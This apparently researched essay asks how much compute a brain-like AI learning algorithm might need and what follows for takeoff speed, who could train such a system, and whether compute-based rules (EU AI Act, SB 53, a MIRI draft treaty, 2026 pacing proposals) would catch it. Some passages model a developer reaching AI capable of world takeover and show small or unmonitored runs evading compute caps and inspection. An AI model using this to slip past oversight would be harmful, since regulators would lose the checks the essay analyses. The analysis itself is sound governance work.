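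Learning algorithms are harder to test than proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without any experiment, but it can't check whether a program is generally intelligent, because nobody has formally stated what that means. Researchers have to train a learner and see what it can do. A million chips could run about 3,500 experiments a day at 10^22 FLOP each, but experiments that small cannot show what the learner would understand after years of experience. The proof therefore makes it more plausible that AI could find a brain-like algorithm, but doesn't show that it will. If AI this capable searches for several years and finds nothing, that will be stronger evidence than human researchers' past failures that the algorithm is hard to find.

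If AI did find it, the remaining work could go quickly. Ten thousand AI researchers working at human speed would complete thirty person-years in about 26 hours, although the experiments might take much longer. The discovery would also probably happen inside a company with a large cluster, so the reserve in the table would be available at once. But the new learner would improve on AI that could already do original research, so the jump in ability would be smaller than the one Byrnes described.

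### How soon, and whether it would be a jump

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Alexander, estimates how long the next breakthrough might take. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, a formula that matches Alexander's figures is:

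chance of another within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

The 25% figures in the first two rows below are Alexander's, and the others follow from the formula.

| A breakthrough as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 38% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 13% |

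Alexander expected the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to bring the date forward. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of row, and a brain-like algorithm could belong in any of them. The rule also estimates when some breakthrough of that size will come, and the next one may be unrelated to the brain. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years for his own version, but said nobody knows. A participant in the discussion of his post gave AGI about a 20% chance within ten years if progress with current methods stalls, partly because researchers can now run many experiments that each use a human lifetime of compute.

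Alexander agreed with Byrnes that little time would pass between the discovery and its full use. Developers spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they would not have to do again.

From there Alexander reached the much calmer conclusion that companies would adopt a new method only when language models stopped improving, and that progress would then continue from the same point at about the same rate. That would be true if the method needed a whole cluster to match the best language models, as in the last row of the earlier table. But a method that matched them on ten chips would surpass them as soon as a company gave it the rest of the cluster.

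### An explosion from software alone

AI that can discover algorithms might speed up its own development even if it never finds a brain-like one. In a software-only singularity, AI researchers improve AI software, which provides more and better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Greenblatt and Alex Mallen discussed this possibility shortly after DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that it is feasible at about 50%.

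The estimate starts from recent history. Greenblatt reckoned that algorithms had been getting 3 to 4 times as efficient each year, while the hardware used for research grew fourfold. Research labour grew 1.6-fold, after an allowance for people duplicating one another's work. Greenblatt also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. A reader corrected the way Greenblatt had combined these numbers. With the correction, the growth rates are:

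algorithms: *r* = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253

research inputs: *q* = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.837

If each doubling of efficiency gives *m* doublings of AI labour, progress on a fixed number of chips accelerates when:

0.6 × *m* × *r* / *q* > 1

Greenblatt's first guess for *m* was 1.1, which makes the left side 0.99, almost exactly on the boundary. Small changes in the inputs move it well to either side. If doubling efficiency quadrupled the useful labour, so that *m* was 2, the result would be 1.8. If compute had a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the result would be 0.54. The higher weight would be appropriate if many past improvements helped only in larger training runs, as the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests. The 50% therefore reflects how uncertain these inputs remain given the available data.

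Even with a result below 1, a sudden supply of AI researchers would make progress jump and then gradually slow down. In this model, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips for experiments counts as about 63 times as much research input. A brain-like learner that could run in many copies might add that much labour within weeks of its discovery. But all the growth rates above come from language models, so they are a poor guide to how quickly researchers could improve a different kind of algorithm.

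Greenblatt and Mallen were more concerned with whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world before using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold. New chip factories take years to build and involve many companies and governments, so a developer who needed them would give everyone else some warning and influence. They put the chance that a developer could do without new factories at 75%, and the chance that this would happen at 60%, provided that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. They list a hardware overhang and a large algorithmic advance among the ways it could happen, separately from a software-only singularity.

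One reader thought these numbers were too high, because AI had so far progressed through hardware, algorithms and spending growing together. The reader saw no reason for algorithms to start improving faster than the other two at that level of ability. Finding a brain-like algorithm would be a reason if its first working version needed only a small part of the chips already installed.

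## 2025 and 2026: who is looking for such an algorithm and how many could use it

Several new companies are trying to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience, but they disagree about how much hardware this will take. Their founders include David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the companies' shared case that imitation alone probably cannot take AI far beyond what people already know.

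They expected the next programs to differ from language models in four ways. Each would have one continuous stream of experience lasting years, instead of separate conversations. It would act through software, instruments and robots as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material, rather than a person's opinion of its answer. It would also plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

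Silver and Sutton believed that "today's technology, with appropriately chosen algorithms" was already a strong enough foundation. That is close to the overhang argument, but they did not estimate the compute needed or claim that a machine would learn from as little experience as a person does. They expected experience to "dwarf the scale of human data". Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Like AlphaGo Zero, it needed far more experience than a person could have in a lifetime.

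Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies, and only Sutton's has made low compute a goal.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and by January 2026 was a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April it raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud as its main computing supplier (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

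Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge for itself, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. In Google Cloud's announcement (2026), the company says it expects this system to rediscover language, mathematics and science before going beyond them. The announcement names reinforcement learning as the method but describes no new algorithm.

Ineffable will use "one of the largest clusters" of Google's A5X machines, which contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Google Cloud did not say how many chips the cluster will have. It said the cluster must be this large because a system of this kind has to generate vast amounts of experience, evaluate it and learn from it in real time, so it must run and train the model together.

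In September, Ineffable named six senior recruits cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience to master one video game. If Ineffable builds on that work, it could succeed with an algorithm that still has a very large *k*.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They had been working at Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack. In Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, Carmack described himself and Sutton as somewhat outside the mainstream. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Oak Lab aims to build a program with a trillion parameters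 that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed acknowledged that a trillion-parameter program can't run on 20 watts with current technology, because just storing the parameters would probably take more than that. Sutton reasoned that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so a program that runs on 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. Javed thought the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts.

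Two thousand watts can power about three H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they roughly match Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed. So if Oak Lab's program learned as much from each year as a person does, its *k* would be about 1 on today's hardware.

The design is called OaK, for options and knowledge. An option is a learned way of bringing something about, and the knowledge includes predictions of what each option leads to. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's summary of a conference talk, gives five steps, illustrated here with a door:

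1. The program constructs a feature it can recognise, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with those predictions.

It can then plan a trip as a few large steps instead of thousands of small movements.

All this requires a network that never stops learning. If programmers update an ordinary network on one new example at a time, the changes tend to damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks two changes would cure it. The first gives every weight, or adjustable connection, its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after an error. In the simplest kind of network, the difference is:

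usual method: change in weight *i* = *α* × error × input *i*

with separate step sizes: change in weight *i* = *α*ᵢ × error × input *i*

The program learns each step size *α*ᵢ during training. Weights that hold settled knowledge get tiny step sizes, so new examples barely change them. The second change is to keep adding new units with random weights, because long training uses up the random weights that new learning starts from.

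Oak Lab's first research post tested separate step sizes on data that mixed useful signals with noise. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the new method learned the real pattern, while the standard one also learned the noise. The lab says its methods need orders of magnitude less compute, partly because they do not store or replay old data. This is encouraging, but the test only required separating signal from noise, which is far less than a child learns.

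In a July 2026 talk, Sutton said that nobody can build OaK yet and that AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years, as Hu (2026) reported in the Chinese article *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of Atari games and plans with it, so Sutton went too far when he said in the Sequoia Capital interview that no program has learned a model of its world and then planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no program does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

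### What the chip orders suggest

Ineffable's order does not necessarily mean that its founders expect to need far more than a human lifetime of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.1 billion would buy about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 800 lifetimes. That could be one run with a *k* of 800, or 800 trial lifetimes with a *k* of 1. A company still looking for an efficient algorithm might want as many chips as a company that already had an inefficient one.

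There are also ordinary commercial reasons to order early. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for rent at short notice had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The claim that the cluster is one of the largest comes from a joint announcement by its seller and buyer, who both benefit from making it sound big.

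The reports of Oak Lab's launch mention no comparable order, but this is equally weak evidence for a low *k*. Javed expects new methods to perform worse than language models before they perform better, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. A small laboratory can accept worse results at first, but it could not afford a method with a high *k*, so it has good reason to look for one with a low *k*.

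### How many could pay for a run

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI is known and developed, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch "will probably number in the tens of thousands". He gives no calculation. The table below tests the figure at three values of *k*, using the costs worked out earlier and assuming a three-month run. The counts in the last column are rough guesses.

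| *k* | H100s needed | Cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 | $28,000 | Millions of people and firms, and almost every university and state |
| 1 | 320 | $1.4 million | Tens of thousands of firms, many research universities, most states, some rich individuals |
| 1,000 | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | About a dozen companies and a few states |

At a *k* of 0.02, a run costs about as much as a new car. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists Gadi, an Australian research computer, as having only 16 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which could finish a run in about four months. Almost anyone seriously interested could afford a run. Byrnes's estimate is close to the one in this row, so his figure of tens of thousands must be a guess about how many people would have the skill and desire to do it.

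At a *k* of 1, a good research grant or a start-up's early funding could pay for a run. The run would take about seven months on the 440 A100s of Delta, a university system in Illinois, and 30 hours on Germany's JUPITER, which has 23,536 newer chips. The European Union is setting up 19 "AI Factories" for small firms, researchers and start-ups, each with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents (Sieker, 2025, *Built for Purpose?*).

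Others could rent chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks 75 providers, whose median price in November 2026 was $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100 and $5.45 for the newest ones. A reasonable estimate is therefore that tens of thousands could pay for a run at a *k* of 1, but they could not all train at once. Thirty thousand simultaneous runs would occupy nearly half of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If 1% of that computing power were available, about 640 runs could take place at a time, or 2,500 a year.

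At a *k* of 1,000, few organisations could use such an algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI has its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power.

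Chinese customers own just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, divided among several companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier survey of 500 large systems, put China's share at 15% but covered only a fraction of the world's capacity. At either share, a few Chinese companies could probably manage a run, especially with government help.

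Most governments and universities could not do such a run. JUPITER would take more than three years, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputing was shrinking as companies built faster. The European Union plans five clusters about four times the size of its AI Factories, but each would take more than nine months. Many states could find $1.4 billion, but they would also have to persuade someone to give up 320,000 chips. Ineffable's entire funding round would not cover the cost of the run.

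So Byrnes's number is plausible at a *k* of 1 or less, but about a thousand times too high at a *k* of 1,000. If memory traffic limits the learner and raises every cost about 120-fold, many firms and universities could still pay for a run at a *k* of 0.02, but only large companies, states and a few very well-funded start-ups could at a *k* of 1.

### Finding, copying and running it

The table counts people who could pay for a run if they already had the algorithm. Far fewer are trying to discover it, though some of them have very few resources. Byrnes thinks progress depends mainly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Javed wants Oak Lab to grow slowly to perhaps a few handfuls of people. Roytburg (2025) reports that William Chen and Guan Wang, at 22, received a multimillion-dollar offer from Elon Musk after training a small language model on a tiny set of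 carefully chosen conversations. They turned it down, and Chen later co-founded Sapient Intelligence.

If the discoverers publish the algorithm, everyone in the relevant row of the table can use it once they understand it. It could also spread without publication, because it may fit in a short document or be simple enough for an employee to remember and take to a new job.

Someone who stole a trained model would avoid the cost of training. By the FLOP count, three H100s could run one copy at human speed for about $150 a day. But if the model stores 10^14 synapses at one byte each, holding it in memory would take more than a thousand H100s, and copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take nine days. Unlike a stolen language model, a stolen brain-like learner could keep learning after the theft.

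Running the system at scale would still be limited to a few organisations. The 320 chips that train a learner in three months at a *k* of 1 could afterwards run about 130 copies. At the same rate, Google's chips could run two million. Tens of thousands of organisations might then each have enough artificial workers to match a small research group, while a handful had enough to match a large city's workforce.

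### More actors, or a longer lead?

Better algorithms help both the small and the large. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. Spending *i* buys an amount of compute *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on chip prices, and the algorithm turns that compute into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

When *f*ₐ improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, and they have usually advanced further by the time others catch up.

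How much this lead matters depends on the returns to extra compute. Suppose ability rises by *s* standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, and measure it from the level of an adult human:

ability = *s* × log₁₀(compute / (*k* × 10^24 FLOP))

The next table compares a small developer who can spend $1.4 million on compute with a large one who can spend $1.4 billion, after a new algorithm lowers *k* from 1,000 to 1. The first two values of *s* were used earlier for the climb past human level, and the third is an arbitrary low value.

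| *s* | Small developer, before and after | Large developer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (steep) | −9, then 0 | 0, then +9 |
| 1.2 | −3.6, then 0 | 0, then +3.6 |
| 0.2 (flat) | −0.6, then 0 | 0, then +0.6 |

The access effect is the same in every row because the price of human-level AI always falls from $1.4 billion to $1.4 million. The performance effect is much larger when returns are steep. In the first row, thousands of developers can train a roughly human-level system, but that may matter little compared with a system nine standard deviations better. In the last row, all developers have learners of similar ability, and the large developer's main advantage is the number of copies. If ability has a ceiling that both large and small developers can reach, even the small remaining gap in ability disappears.

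A straight line on this scale is a convenient assumption, and the real curve could bend. A learner that practised in fast simulations, as AlphaGo Zero did, might gain a lot from more compute. One that depended on events in the real world would gain less, because more chips do not make a drug trial finish sooner. Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. If the algorithm worked better at larger scales, as the Transformer does, the gap would widen instead of staying constant.

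Flat returns would not always help small developers. Pilz and colleagues point out that in zero-sum competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better system can take most of the reward.

Their prediction that the largest spenders will be first also assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, which a sudden discovery could prevent. If Oak Lab found an algorithm with a *k* near 1 and kept it secret, it could train a human-level system for $1.4 million while Google's chips were still running older methods. But if returns were steep, Oak Lab would soon want far more hardware than it could buy, and the obvious way to get it would be a deal with one of the companies that own most of the world's chips.

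### Reasons the number could stay small

The owner of such a valuable algorithm would have strong reasons not to publish it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. The largest developers still publish less of their best work, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Secrecy could therefore keep the number of users below ten at first, even at a *k* of 0.02. The secret would probably not last long once others knew that such an algorithm existed and roughly what kind it was. Byrnes accepts that a group far ahead might use its secret to proceed slowly and test for safety, but thinks this would realistically gain months at best.

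Skilled staff may be as scarce as chips. Training a large model is a hard engineering problem, and few people have worked on continual learning for long. Javed says Oak Lab already has most of its first team in mind, because everyone it hires must come to share its founders' view of the problem. But researchers take knowledge with them when they change laboratories. Silver's recruits came largely from DeepMind, and Sutton and Javed came from Keen. A shortage of experts can therefore slow the spread of an algorithm without stopping it.

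A learner also needs experience. Companies with millions of users, laboratories or fleets of robots could provide experience that a small group can't buy, and good simulations are expensive to build. Javed observes that the simulators used to train self-driving cars needed large teams of engineers to correct them whenever they failed to match real roads. Owning the best environments would be an advantage if a system required 10,000 lifetimes of practice, but one that learned as efficiently as a child might need little more than books, videos and a few virtual worlds, which almost anyone could supply.

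## 2023 to 2026: what rules based on compute can reach, and the overhang argument about pauses

If tens of thousands of organisations could afford to train a general AI, governments would have trouble knowing which ones were doing it. Current laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover, and they set their main thresholds well above the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime.

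### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties at two levels of training compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. According to the reference page *EU AI Act*, its provider must then keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

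A model trained with one lifetime of compute would fall between these two thresholds, so its provider would have to document it but not test it for danger. At Byrnes's *k* of 0.02, training would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below both.

A model can also be classed as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute. Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, it qualifies if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, how well the model adapts to new tasks and how autonomously it works. A brain-like learner's modest data set would weigh against classifying it as a systemic risk, but its adaptability should be enough to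 qualify it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

The harder problem is that these duties could begin too late. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive before the new kind of AI becomes a product.

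California's SB 53 applies to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred human lifetimes of compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above this threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and smaller ones must provide a simpler report. The law has no alternative test based on capability, so a company that trained an AGI with 10^24 FLOP would not have to do either for that model, whatever its revenue. If Anthropic's statement about its own training is right, most of its leading Claude models don't exceed the threshold either.

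AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In 2023, Byrnes was not persuaded by the argument that rules can miss small runs because the largest companies will always have stronger systems and can use them to protect everyone else. He doubted that the companies would use their systems that way, and pointed out that governments full of clever people have still not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also thought the danger depends on whether an AI can, say, start a pandemic, even if stronger AIs exist.

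### A draft treaty with a limit of one lifetime

MIRI researchers propose much stricter limits in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

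The ban's threshold happens to equal the usual estimate of human lifetime compute. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because some models close to the frontier in 2025 had used only a few times that much compute.

| *k* | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 × 10^22 | Below both marks | Not covered | Needs approval |
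| 1 | 10^24 | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered | At the limit |
| 1,000 | 10^27 | Presumed systemic risk | Covered | Banned |

To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

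Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak do 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At a *k* of 1, a run on them would take almost five years, so inspectors would have some chance of hearing about it. At a *k* of 0.02, it would take about five weeks. Doing the run without approval would break the agreement, but no inspector would be watching those chips. The same allowance would cover about 190 RTX 4090 gaming cards, and manufacturers had sold some 130,000 of those by January 2023, mostly to individuals. The allowance is much safer if memory traffic is what limits a brain-like learner, as Cannell argues, because the five-week run would then take nearly twelve years.

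Scher and colleagues give three reasons why limits on compute would not be enough. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then in less than six years a training run at the limit could match Grok 4, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and expect that another such jump could come with little warning. Finally, they write that methods other than deep learning might succeed with far less compute, and that "the agreement would not be robust to their success". They therefore want to restrict research as well.

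### What the proposals of November 2026 would notice

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes rules that depend less on counting FLOP. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

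Whether anyone would notice a small run under these rules depends mainly on who did it. The rules are meant for frontier AI companies, so a start-up that had never trained a leading model could finish a $1.4 million run before any of them applied to it. Inside a large company, the embedded evaluators would probably be the first outsiders to notice. Amodei wants them to have roughly the access of an employee, so they could hear about a surprising experiment from the people who ran it. A risk assessment is less likely to help, because it would be due when a company starts to train a new frontier model, and nobody may suspect that a 42-minute experiment will produce one. The capability thresholds would cover the result however little compute went into it, if somebody tested it.

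Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that such a rule, applied to every model from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a brain-like learner, the wait would not slow the fastest step, because if the learner first worked on a thousand chips, its human developers could train a stronger version on a million without its help. Amodei's proposed government power to block training could stop them, but only if officials knew in time.

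Other proposals from the same month target the compute used for search. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would slow a search but hardly affect the final run. With 15% of its compute, a company with a million chips could still do five runs of 10^24 FLOP or about 520 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each day.

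Such a cap also requires auditors to know about all the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade the cap by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. At a *k* of 1, 320 rented chips would be enough for that work.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining as something the measure would miss. A brain-like learner would be an extreme case, because if it had never practised predicting text, it would score badly and look harmless.

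### Would a pause make the jump larger?

Some people oppose slowing AI down because of the overhang. They argue that chips would pile up while developers waited, so progress would jump when work resumed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, writing that building AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang. The following month, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That September, the researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely. The idea goes back at least to Shulman and Sandberg's comparison of early and late software.

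Some people still make a broader form of the objection. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development as the risks become clearer. Amodei also opposes a pause, but mainly because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and does not want to give up AI's benefits.

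An example shows when the stock of chips matters. Suppose all work on more capable AI stops for five years, and someone runs a brain-like algorithm on the day it resumes. In one case, the largest cluster still has a million H100-equivalents. In the other, it has grown 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. The reserve is how much more compute the cluster could supply than the learner needs to reach human level in a month.

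| | No chip growth | Chips grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in the cluster | 1 million | 98 million |
| Training time, *k* = 1 | 42 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Training time, *k* = 1,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Reserve, *k* = 1 | 1,000× | about 100,000× |
| Reserve, *k* = 1,000 | none | about 100× |
| Copies at human speed afterwards | 400,000 | 39 million |

The right-hand column is based on an optimistic rate of growth. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 98 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 80 gigawatts, so growth would have to be slower or chips much more efficient.

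The objection has some force if *k* is 1,000, because there is no reserve today and five years of chip growth would create one. At the rates used earlier, a hundredfold reserve corresponds to between 2.4 and 6 standard deviations of ability. Much the same would happen with existing methods, since a company could go straight to a training run a hundred times larger than any before the pause.

If *k* is 1, the surplus already exists. Byrnes made this reply in 2023, when he wrote that the horse had "long ago left the barn". The largest training runs first reached 10^24 FLOP in about 2021, so a learner that efficient would have had to arrive by then to avoid a surplus. Finding it in 2027 rather than 2032 would still leave an overhang.

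Haste could still make the overhang smaller, which Byrnes's reply leaves out. If each tenfold increase in compute adds three standard deviations of ability, today's reserve is already enough to go from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best human's, and more chips would change little. If each adds only 1.2, today's reserve falls short, but five years of chip growth would make up the difference. That growth would also allow about a hundred times as many copies, whatever the value of *k*. So at a *k* of 1, haste might still reduce the danger, but only if extra compute brings fairly small gains or the number of copies matters most.

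The objection also depends on a pause delaying the discovery. Chips will accumulate with or without a pause, and an unknown algorithm can't use them until somebody finds it. If researchers would find it in 2032 either way, a pause on large training runs would not increase the number of chips available by then. It might even reduce that number, because companies would have less reason to buy chips. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities and only 19% to serve customers.

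A pause that also limited chip production would stay close to the left-hand column. The MIRI draft would only partly achieve this, because under it new chips would be tracked and their use monitored, but existing chips would remain. Scher and colleagues admit that this could leave little time to stop a country that broke the agreement. If the coalition scrapped both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accepted the shorter warning so that people could keep using current AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate. But they think a five-year halt might be too short, and more chips would accumulate during a longer one if production continued.

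Byrnes has a different worry about a pause aimed at language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that campaigns against these models can help the researchers who want to replace them, since those researchers can say they dislike language models too. He thinks most of them sincerely describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or adaptable, although its effect is to make AI more powerful. A ban on large training runs could add to this by leaving experts only methods that need little compute to work on legally. Byrnes bases his view on people whose work he knows, and no one has measured how many would switch. If many did, such a pause could bring a brain-like algorithm closer.

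### Limits on research into algorithms

Stopping that would mean restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, as they do for nuclear and chemical weapons. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

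That last check would catch a new algorithm running in a monitored data centre, but not one running on somebody's desktop computer. The draft at first restricts only some machine-learning research, and would extend the ban to other kinds of AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. According to Byrnes, a brain-like learner would not seem likely to lead there until it was nearly finished.

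Byrnes would like AGI to arrive later, but he considers regulation of this research so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He says that controlling small experiments and what people publish about them would be "a hell of an ask". He also expects researchers to convince regulators that their work is about safety, because the researchers believe it themselves. He has more hope for educating people about the risks of AI other than language models, which he thinks would delay AGI only slightly but would also strengthen safety research.

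The two sides are partly talking about different people. Governments could probably list most of the engineers who know how to train a leading language model, but the person who discovers a brain-like algorithm might be a neuroscientist, or a student with one graphics card, and would be much harder to identify in advance.

A narrower rule could let the research continue but forbid researchers to publish the algorithm. Restricting one finished discovery would be easier to justify than restricting a whole field, and it could keep the number of capable actors small for a while. But it would leave the algorithm with whoever found it and keep outside safety researchers from studying it. It would also do little to prevent the discovery, since the ideas leading up to it may all look harmless when researchers publish them.

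Forethought doubts that limits on algorithms can work while training runs keep growing. The plan *AI 2040*, for instance, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. But with runs that large, researchers would almost certainly notice an idea that, like the Transformer, helps more at larger scales. Under a firm cap on training, such ideas are less useful and harder to notice, so Forethought sees less need to ban research than Scher and colleagues do.

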